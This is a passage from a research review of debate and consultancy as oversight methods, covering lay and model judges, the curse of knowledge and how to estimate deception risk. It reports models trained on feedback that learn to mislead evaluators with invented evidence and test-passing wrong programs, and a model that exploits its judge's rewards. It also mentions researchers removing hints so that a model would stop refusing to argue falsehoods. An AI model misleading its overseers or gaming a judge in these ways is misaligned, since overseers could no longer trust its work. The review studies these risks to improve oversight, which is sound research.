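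This correction turns part of the finding into a prediction about laypeople. Other physicists could check whether experts can find the flaws, but only a test with lay judges could show whether laypeople find the arguments suspicious. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can use this strategy successfully. The researchers had come up with a number of the arguments, "eyeballed them" and thought that the strategy seemed to work in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. That fairly describes the Bernoulli debate, but there is much less evidence that the strategy works for all of the physics questions.

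Barnes also seems to have tried to account for knowing more than a judge. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. But Barnes would have had no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable in quantum physics, and a lay judge is in the same position with mechanics. Without this comparison, an expert might have assumed that judges would notice something fishy too.

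A low opinion of laypeople could still have made the researchers too pessimistic. They had watched crowd workers rush and reason badly, and may have come to expect little from judges, even though the later screening was meant to exclude such people. Knowing the answer can offset this pessimism, but probably not by much when the argument is obfuscated, because an expert who cannot find the flaw is less likely to assume that a layperson will. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that a usable method fails and abandon it.

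## What non-expert human judges do in debate and consultancy

Since 2022 several groups have published figures for how often lay judges are right, which the OpenAI team did not do. The judges in these experiments differ mainly in why they did not know the answer. Some had too little time to read a text, some never saw the text, and some knew nothing about the subject. An informed expert can probably imagine some kinds of ignorance more easily than others.

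### Readers in a hurry

In the one-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues, 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question about a long story. On some questions they could only search the story, on others they also saw quotations that professional writers had chosen, and on others they saw the writers' arguments as well.

With the story alone, judges were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%. The writers had good reason to work hard on false answers, because they earned 50 cents for each judge they persuaded of a false answer and only 10 cents for a true one.

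In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges reported that they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These judges did about as well as those who had used the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments because debaters normally reply to each other and the writers had not. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. With the story and quotations, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be chance.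 A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure cut wrong answers to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments, but judges then abstained on about a fifth of the questions.

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim the story learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay the debaters little attention. If they are right, these two experiments are weak evidence about overseers who get all their information from a system.

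### Hiding the story

In their own experiments, Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judges, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so judges could trust the wording.

Using judges who haven't read the story solves a problem that the OpenAI team had struggled with. The judges really do lack the crucial knowledge, so nobody has to imagine how a person without it would react. Almost anyone who hasn't read the story can be a judge, and the experimenters don't need a quiz to find out how little someone knows. They can also be fairly sure of the ground truth, since several people have read the story without a time limit and agreed on the answer.

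Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a person. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. Michael and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

Debate and consultancy differed more in deception risk than in accuracy. Every wrong verdict in a debate is a win for the false answer, so false answers won 16% of the time. In consultancy, they won 40% of the time when a person argued for them. The other errors in consultancy came from judges who disbelieved an honest consultant, which lowers accuracy but does not involve deception.

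Judges also had to state how sure they were, and their score depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who declared even odds at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human debates did better than this on average, at −0.89, but judges of human consultancies did worse, at −1.24, because consultancies ran longer and judges were too confident in some wrong answers.

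When GPT-4 argued, judges' accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. As the arguers improved from GPT-4 to skilled humans, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a better result with language models as debaters, again using judges who lacked information that the debaters had. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% for a naive baseline. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive also made non-expert judges better at identifying the truth. This is encouraging, but it applies only when each persuasive debater faces an equally persuasive opponent.

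### A missing story and a missing concept

In one debate published by Michael and colleagues, the question was whether Pashkov, a Russian spy who sells small arms to Cuban agents, wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats or to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50% for the correct answer, scapegoats, then dropped to 30% because the debater defending it did not seem to have quoted anything about arms. The judge asked for evidence of how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and the judge ended the debate at 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, where the consultant defended the false answer, the judge got it wrong.

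The judge in the debate had never read the story, but a sentence or two could supply the missing facts. Because the judge knew what framing someone means, they knew what to ask for and what the invoice proved. A layperson considering the melting ice cube may know that the cube floats, that the bubble contains air and that air weighs very little, and still not see that these facts settle the question, because a reader without the relevant concepts cannot use the facts even when they are on the screen.

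Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a "limited notion of expertise gap", and that their result may not carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. This gap is also probably the easiest for an expert to keep in mind. A debater is unlikely to forget that the judge hasn't read the story, just as adults in false-belief tasks seldom forget that a character was out of the room. Experts find it much harder to remember what it was like not to understand a concept such as buoyancy.

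Even so, Michael and colleagues saw signs of the curse of knowledge. In early trials, judges could not speak during the debate, which continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Many of these debates ended too early because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their own argument, and the researchers suggest the curse of knowledge as a possible cause. They give no figures for these trials, so the size of the error is unknown. In the final version, judges stated their probabilities after every round and decided when to stop.

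Several of the researchers behind these experiments later tried to test a real gap in understanding. They recruited people who had never programmed, showed them a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers, and judges could search the web. The researchers ran two pilots with five judges each, and every judge completed two debates and two consultancies. They then dropped the project in this form.

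The attempt failed because the models were bad at arguing for wrong outputs. GPT-4 Turbo could not do so competently even on easy questions. On harder questions, Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes even when defending the right output. It also refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove those hints. They tried giving the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's steps, but this made little difference.

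Judges did well in consultancy, which the researchers took as a sign that the test was invalid. If a lone consultant can't exploit the judges' ignorance by lying, a good result for debate doesn't show that debate protects ignorant judges. Models are now far better at programming and persuasion, so the test would probably be more informative today, although researchers would still need a model willing to argue for a falsehood.

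On average, the judges visited fewer than one website per session. An informed person might not have predicted this, because to a programmer it seems obvious that judges should ask both models what to look up and then check it.

### Training a model to win approval

All of these false arguments came from people or models told to defend a particular answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback produces convincing falsehoods without such instructions. They trained small models to answer questions about stories and write short programs. The models chose their own answers, as in open consultancy.

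The evaluators were limited mainly by time. The 35 people who judged answers about stories had the full text but only three minutes to check each answer. Another ten, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

After training, evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. When the training signal came from people's ratings of answers about stories, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. When it came from people's general preferences between chatbot replies, acceptance rose from 47% to 70%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. With the story-based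 signal, 58.5% of all the evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle causal errors. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and the models learned to meet that standard.

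Such changes make an expert's estimate more dangerous. Suppose researchers measure the original 41% with real evaluators and then, to save money, ask an expert with a bias weight of 0.40 to assess the trained model. The expert predicts 39%, and the researchers conclude that training has changed nothing, although the true figure is now 65%.

The programming evaluators all knew how to program, so Wen and colleagues' results are better evidence about overseers who are short of time than about overseers who lack the concepts. An expert who spends an hour on an answer could easily underestimate what someone misses in three minutes, but would at least know that the other person had less time.

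### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A judge in a typical debate experiment starts with no reason to favour either side, but someone who supervises a model that is right three times out of four has a good reason to believe it. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on people in this second position, who knew that the model's answers were usually but not always correct.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered one two-choice question on each of four subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered once, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

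Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its original answers would have given them 75%. When the model's original answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A model that kept its lies consistent would give them fewer contradictions to find.

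Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% overall and the others 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who had read both did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it fits the idea that an opposing argument helps most when the overseer is about to trust a mistake.

The other experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. Half of the participants also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. For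 the funeral sentence, the list began with the exact meanings of the two words that differed.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The research therefore left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, from 50% to 90%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers.

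Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. The suggested cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong explanation can contain many true statements, and participants may have treated each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 people in the second half of the study, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right.

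The lists also come close to a test of expert prediction. Subject experts reviewed the lists for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that each list had at least one item likely to lead a non-expert's research in a helpful direction. Yet people with a list did no better on those questions than people without one. This looks like the curse of knowledge. Someone who knows that a translation depends on one word can see at once which item matters, while all six look worth checking to a beginner. However, the experts did not predict how many people would reach the right answer. They also considered only about 40% of all the items useful, so they may not have expected much.

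The researchers also reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had done better with an assistant than either did alone. Participants who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps the successful ones answered when they knew the subject and copied the assistant when they didn't. That would raise their scores without any skill at detecting errors, and it would stop working once the assistant knew everything they knew. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.)

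### Lay judges in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges on debates between current or recent models. The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read about little-known developments, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. The experimenters relied on the judges' unfamiliarity with the subject rather than hiding text, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about it. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side, and each person judged only one question.

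Judges improved with debate but not with consultancy, though after a debate they still chose the false answer 42% of the time. The two groups started at different levels, and with about a hundred people per condition, the 9-point difference in their final scores could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better established.

Judges' confidence was a fairly useful sign of whether they were right. Of the judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Taking a vote among several judges gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

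In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) again hid the text from the judges. The 369 judges, who had not read the detective story, decided which of two suspects was guilty after two model debaters had each accused one of them. For the false answer, Liu and colleagues used the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often voted guilty. This is a good way to find a plausible false answer without asking someone who knows the solution to guess what looks plausible.

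In 64 of the 68 debates, one debater used a rhetorical trick: relying on the judge's first impressions, using faulty logic, adding professional-sounding jargon or writing more. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and could help either the true or the false accusation. The estimates for individual tricks were between 7 and 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any one trick.

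Only 88 judges correctly identified the side that had used a trick, so most missed something that an expert might have expected them to notice. Those 88 chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges.

Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may matter less than this suggests, because they used only four stories and kept the order of speakers the same for each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier.

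These accuracy figures are far below the 84% that Michael and colleagues found. Their judges had more practice, got feedback after every debate and could question the debaters. They could also ask for more quotations and knew the quotations were genuine, whereas judges in the 2026 experiments had no way to check a debater's claims. Other results suggest that checkable evidence matters. In the one-round experiment, quotations helped the hurried readers but arguments did not. Among judges who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't show that the focus made them more accurate, because careful judges may both look for physical evidence and reason well in other ways.

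| Experiment | Why the judge did not know the answer | Source of the false argument | How often the false answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds to search the story | Writer with an opponent | 28–32% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Five minutes to search the story | Writers on both sides | 21%, with 7% abstaining |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | Never saw the story | Person with an opponent | 16% |
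| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Never saw the story | Person alone | 40% |
| Khan and colleagues | Lacked the debaters' information | Model with an opponent | 12% |
| Wen and colleagues, story-based signal | Three minutes with the story | Model alone | 41% before training, 65% after |
| *Confirmation bias*, GPT-3.5 | Little knowledge of the subject | Model that was usually right | 63% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Unfamiliar subject | Model with an opponent | 42% |
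| Liu and colleagues | Never saw the story | Model with an opponent | 37% when the truth came first, 59% when it came second |

The questions differ too much for a ranking of methods. But the spread, from 12% to 65%, is a problem for any expert who has only the text of an argument. To predict a verdict, the expert also needs to know how much time the judge has, whether anyone will reply to the argument, what the judge can check and how much the judge already trusts the source. Tullis and Feder blame poor predictions mainly on a lack of information about other people, and such an expert lacks most of this information.

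### Lies that nobody tried

Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed what the researchers considered a clear argument from the honest side. They conclude that better debaters and better-trained judges could raise accuracy further.

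The people who sorted these errors knew the right answers. They had to predict whether an unused quotation would have changed the mind of a judge who hadn't read the story, and an argument can look clear mainly because the reader already knows its conclusion. The curse of knowledge would make the honest side's missed opportunities look more decisive than they were.

Their analysis also covers only the debates that the honest side lost. In the 130 or so that it won, the dishonest debater may have overlooked a better lie. Michael and colleagues recognise that anyone who thinks of one still has to guess whether the judge would have believed it. An expert with a high bias weight would dismiss many good lies as too obvious, and might decide that the debaters had already tried the best ones. Measuring the 84% required no such guess because the story was hidden from the judges, but predicting whether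 the 84% would hold against a better liar would require one.

Researchers can rely less on guesses by trying new lies on real judges. Liu and colleagues did this with their four tricks, but they first tested each version on six language models. They rewrote it unless at least one model moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. Wen and colleagues used training to find what worked, so nobody had to foresee it. Neither approach shows how much room for improvement is left. For example, obfuscated arguments caused no significant trouble in the debates about stories, but those questions may have been too easy for a debater to need them.

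### Predictions that nobody recorded

None of these studies measured ω, because none asked informed people to predict the judges' verdicts before seeing them. They do report the other numbers needed to calculate it. Dishonest human consultants fooled 40% of judges. If they had expected to fool 24%, their bias weight would have been 0.40.

After each session, the debaters who worked with Michael and colleagues filled in a form about the quality of the evidence and the soundness of the judge's reasoning. They had already seen the verdict, so their answers can't serve as predictions, and hindsight bias may have affected them.

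Parrish and colleagues had people who had read the stories rate the first-round arguments on a ten-point scale. Arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5 and those for wrong answers 7.2. The raters were judging whether the writer could have made a better case for the assigned answer, a definition that Parrish and colleagues chose so as not to penalise arguments for being false. The small gap therefore doesn't show that informed readers can appreciate a good false argument, since a rater could give one full marks and still expect it to convince nobody.

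Researchers could now collect the missing predictions fairly easily, because Michael and colleagues and both of the 2026 teams released their data. They could show the debates to people who know the answers and people who don't, and ask both groups what the original judges decided. This would test calibration better than resolution. Liu and colleagues, for instance, planned for only five judges for each debate that contained a trick. Researchers could pool the verdicts from all these debates to test whether experts underestimate deception on average, but five verdicts per debate are too few to identify which debates were the most misleading.

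## Language models as simulated weak judges

Language models cost less than human non-experts, but they are useful stand-ins only if the arguments that mislead a model also mislead people. The leading models know more physics, law and medicine than most laypeople, so experimenters who want a weak judge usually choose a less capable model, hide information from the judge, or tell a capable model to act like someone who knows less.

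### Weaker models and hidden texts

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues simulated weak judges both by using weaker models and by hiding texts from the judge. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5. In some tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge could not see. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the debaters and the judge saw the same question, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability. These models are now obsolete, but later experiments found some of the same patterns.

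Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone when an article was hidden from the judge, though judges did better still when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

Hiding a text from a model creates a real gap in its information, as long as the text was not in its training data. Debaters can easily fill that gap by quoting the text. As with human judges, though, a quotation can supply a missing fact but not a missing concept.

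Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against it, they accepted a wrong answer much less often. So the simulated judges responded to the oversight method, as real judges should.

Language models' weaknesses may still differ from a layperson's. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers train models mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. A model could then judge badly for reasons unrelated to what people find hard. They suggested studies with human judges as a comparison.

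### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on tasks where the judge sees everything. One model writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, the critic, writes whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic, and the first model defends its own solution.

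They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score for three pairs of models and made no clear difference for two.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic | How often the judge checked the work, without and with a critic |
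|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

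The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judges checked less after a critic gave its opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Five pairs are too few to show which of these problems mattered more.

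A post about the same experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the success, the program had to build a tree of n connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program only rejected totals below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3, below the minimum of 5, and rejected the program.

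In the failure, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic reported this error. The judge made a table that appeared to test this case, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

An expert who read this debate would probably expect the objection to settle it, because anyone can run a short program with zero as the input. This judge saw the objection and still got the answer wrong. Human judges can also fail to make easy checks. For example, non-programmers rarely used the web search that Michael and colleagues gave them. But Elasky and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show which of the five judges is most like a layperson.

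Knowing how well a model solves problems doesn't help much in choosing a judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved 13% of the logic puzzles and made good use of criticism, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and made poor use of it. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that different kinds of weakness can affect deception risk differently. A judge chosen for its low benchmark score won't necessarily miss the same things that people do.

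In the three pairs that benefited, adding a critic lowered the judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. For the larger Qwen pair, however, about half of the apparent benefit of debate depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The gain in the overall score fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. Their original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions.

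Leaving out the rebuttals after the critic's first message made almost no difference. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions with or without them. Omitting them would usefully shorten the protocol if the result also held for people, but it may not. The human judge in the debate about the Russian spy was convinced only after asking for more evidence. An experimenter who designed a protocol using only model judges might remove exchanges that people need.

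Letting a simulated judge check a few facts may not improve its judgments. If the dishonest side makes a true but irrelevant remark, the judge may verify it and trust that side more. People who spent 20 minutes researching GPT-4's wrong answers seem to have made much the same mistake.

### Training against a model judge

A simulated judge's weaknesses have a larger effect when the judge also supplies the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with known answers and let a model judge set the rewards. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces human raters with a model.) When they trained a single model this way, its true accuracy rose at first, but soon peaked and then fell. The judge's rewards kept rising even as accuracy fell, because the model was still getting better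 at convincing the judge. Training two models to debate each other reduced the problem.

Debate does not entirely prevent models from exploiting a weak judge. In earlier work reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters trained with a weaker model as judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge.

Wen and colleagues showed that training on feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to people. With a simulated judge, the model learns to exploit that particular judge. Some of what it learns, such as confident wording, might also work on people, while other tricks, such as a phrase that happens to trigger approval, might work only on the judge. The rate at which a trained model fools a simulated judge could therefore be well above the rate at which it would fool people. It could also be too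 low, since training did not reward tricks that work only on people.

### Can a model set aside what it knows?

A layperson who has never studied buoyancy may still read well, remember the start of a conversation and be wary of salesmen. A small model may know as little physics but also lose track of the argument. Hiding a text from the judge does not control its general knowledge. These limitations make it tempting to tell a capable model to play a layperson, as Zhou and colleagues did with their simulated website owner.

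It is hard to specify what the simulated layperson doesn't know. If the prompt only says "you have never studied physics", the model has to work out which steps of the bubble argument such a person would accept. But adding that the judge doesn't realise the weight of the trapped air matters points out the flaw to the model. According to Tullis and Feder, people who know the answer have a similar problem.

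A model playing a layperson may reject more false arguments than a layperson would because of the curse of knowledge. In that case, it tried to predict a layperson's judgment and got it wrong. But it may instead have ignored the role and given its own answer, perhaps because developers train models to answer correctly. If so, its accuracy should be about the same with the role as without it.

A model can also stay in the role but misjudge how people reason. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, by Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and others, describes one such mistake. A model with this assumption would expect a layperson to notice that a conclusion does not follow, or to distrust a speaker who dodges a question. It could underestimate deception risk even if it had completely set aside the correct answer. Human experts may have this problem too, but it is not the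 curse of knowledge, and hiding the answer would not fix it.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Fischhoff needed separate groups of students because people who have heard the outcome of a war cannot go back to not knowing it. But an experimenter can ask a model to predict laypeople's verdicts with the correct answer in the prompt, then ask again in a new session without it. The difference between the two predictions shows the effect of having seen the answer, and the experimenter can use it to calculate the bias weight ω. This works for an invented story or a hidden document, but not for Archimedes' principle, which the model learned in training and cannot unlearn.

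### Giving a model false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to testing whether models can set knowledge aside. The researchers gave each model judge a belief about a subject in its instructions, true for half of the judges and false for the rest. One false belief was that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. After reading a debate about these statements, the judge chose again.

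Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 85% of the time with no assigned belief, 91% with a true one, and only 13% with a false one. The assigned belief therefore affected its answers, and a false one led it to answer wrongly on many questions it otherwise got right.

The model may even have played the role too strictly. People tend to have only weak beliefs about such unfamiliar subjects, but the instructions gave the model a definite one. The debate should have exposed the mistake, but afterward the misinformed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 8% of the time, even less often than before. Human judges in the same study became more accurate.

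Other models changed their answers more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given false beliefs, rose from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The instructions asked the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of these changes may therefore reflect how each model balanced the two instructions rather than how persuasive the debate was.

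The researchers also tried stronger methods on three small open models, including changing the models' internal activity while they answered. With the strongest combination, the answers fit the assigned belief 79% of the time. But with every method, reading a debate lowered the judges' accuracy, by 8 to 11 points on average.

The table shows how often each judge chose the false statement after a debate. An experimenter would have reported this rate as the deception risk.

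| Judge | With no assigned belief | With assigned beliefs, half of them false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 46% |
| People | 42% | – |

Without assigned beliefs, every model's error rate was far lower than people's. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong half as often as people, the same underestimate an expert with an ω of 0.5 would make. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong a tenth as often, like an expert with an ω of 0.9. The models were answering for themselves and already knew most of the answers, so these numbers do not measure a bias in predicting other people's verdicts. Still, an experimenter who used the models as stand-ins for people would have made a dangerous method look safe.

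The figures with assigned beliefs look much better. All five are within 7 points of the human figure, which itself has a margin of error of about 10 points. This match is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers gave half of the judges a false belief. Judges who simply stuck to what they had been told would be wrong about 50% of the time, as would judges who guessed at random. Claude Sonnet 4 reached its 49% by being wrong 92% of the time with a false belief and 7% of the time with a true one, and we can learn almost nothing from such a judge about which arguments are persuasive.

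An experimenter who used only one model as the judge could also have concluded that debate helps, makes little difference or does serious harm, depending on the model. When the judges were assigned no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, and the larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts.

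### More verdicts from the same model

Models are cheap to run, so an experimenter can collect enough verdicts to make the margin of error tiny. But that margin only measures uncertainty about the model's behaviour. If Gemini 3 Flash chooses the false statement 4% of the time and people choose it 42% of the time, another ten thousand verdicts from the model will only make the 4% estimate more precise.

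In the same study, voting among people improved accuracy, but a panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not do significantly better than a panel of three. When the copies discussed the debate, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In panels of three, outvoted judges who had the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while outvoted judges who had the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time.

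Panels of seven different judges did better than panels of seven identical ones. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the identical panels' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. The researchers mixed the panels by varying both the model and the demographic details in its instructions, so they cannot tell which of these helped. Either way, collecting many verdicts from one model is not equivalent to asking many people.

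### Personas and agreement with people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used more detailed roles and matched them to real participants. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim, or a single copy acted as a consultant, and the judge could ask questions.

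Debate raised people's accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61% to 60%. Consultants still misled many judges, which the average doesn't show. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, the share of judges who believed it rose from 39% to 63%. In debate, judges chose the wrong answer 30% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same claims, both as itself and with personas, which were descriptions that matched the age, sex, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in the study. The personas made its accuracy less like the people's. GPT-4o was right in 77% to 79% of debates with a persona, compared with 70% for both the people and GPT-4o without one.

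The researchers see this as a sign that models with personas could supervise other models well. They may be right, since a supervisor should be as accurate as possible. But a stand-in for a weak overseer should be wrong as often as the overseer and on the same arguments. By that standard, the personas made GPT-4o a worse stand-in, because they lowered the estimated deception risk in debate from 30% to about 22%.

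GPT-4o without a persona had an average error rate of 30.2%, almost the same as the 29.9% for people, but it gave the same verdict as a person in only 68% of debates. If their mistakes were independent, two judges who are each right 70% of the time would both be right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of debates and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree in 58%. The actual figure is 10 points higher, so GPT-4o and people tended to be wrong in the same debates, but the tendency was modest.

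With personas, agreement in debate was 66%. Independent judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time, so the personas seem to have roughly halved the overlap in mistakes. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two people would also sometimes reach different verdicts on the same debate. Still, a judge can be almost perfectly calibrated, as GPT-4o was here, and be a poor guide to which debates mislead people.

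Personas helped more in consultancy, where they raised agreement with people from 52%, close to chance, to 65%. Perhaps people rely more on their existing beliefs when they hear only one side, so a model needs information about those beliefs to predict the verdict. A persona may be worth including for one method and not for another. If an experiment used the same kind of simulated judge for debate and consultancy, the judge could be more realistic for one than for the other, and the experimenter could mistake that for a difference between the methods.

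### Six models and 369 people

Models can also be compared with people on the rhetorical tricks in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged all 68 debates before the 369 people did. Like the people, the models had only the text of the debate. Their instructions asked for their own judgment, so they were not playing laypeople. They may have seen the stories in training, because the mysteries and their solutions come from a public collection. But they named the culprit in only 13 of 24 verdicts on debates without a trick, so they do not seem to have remembered the solutions.

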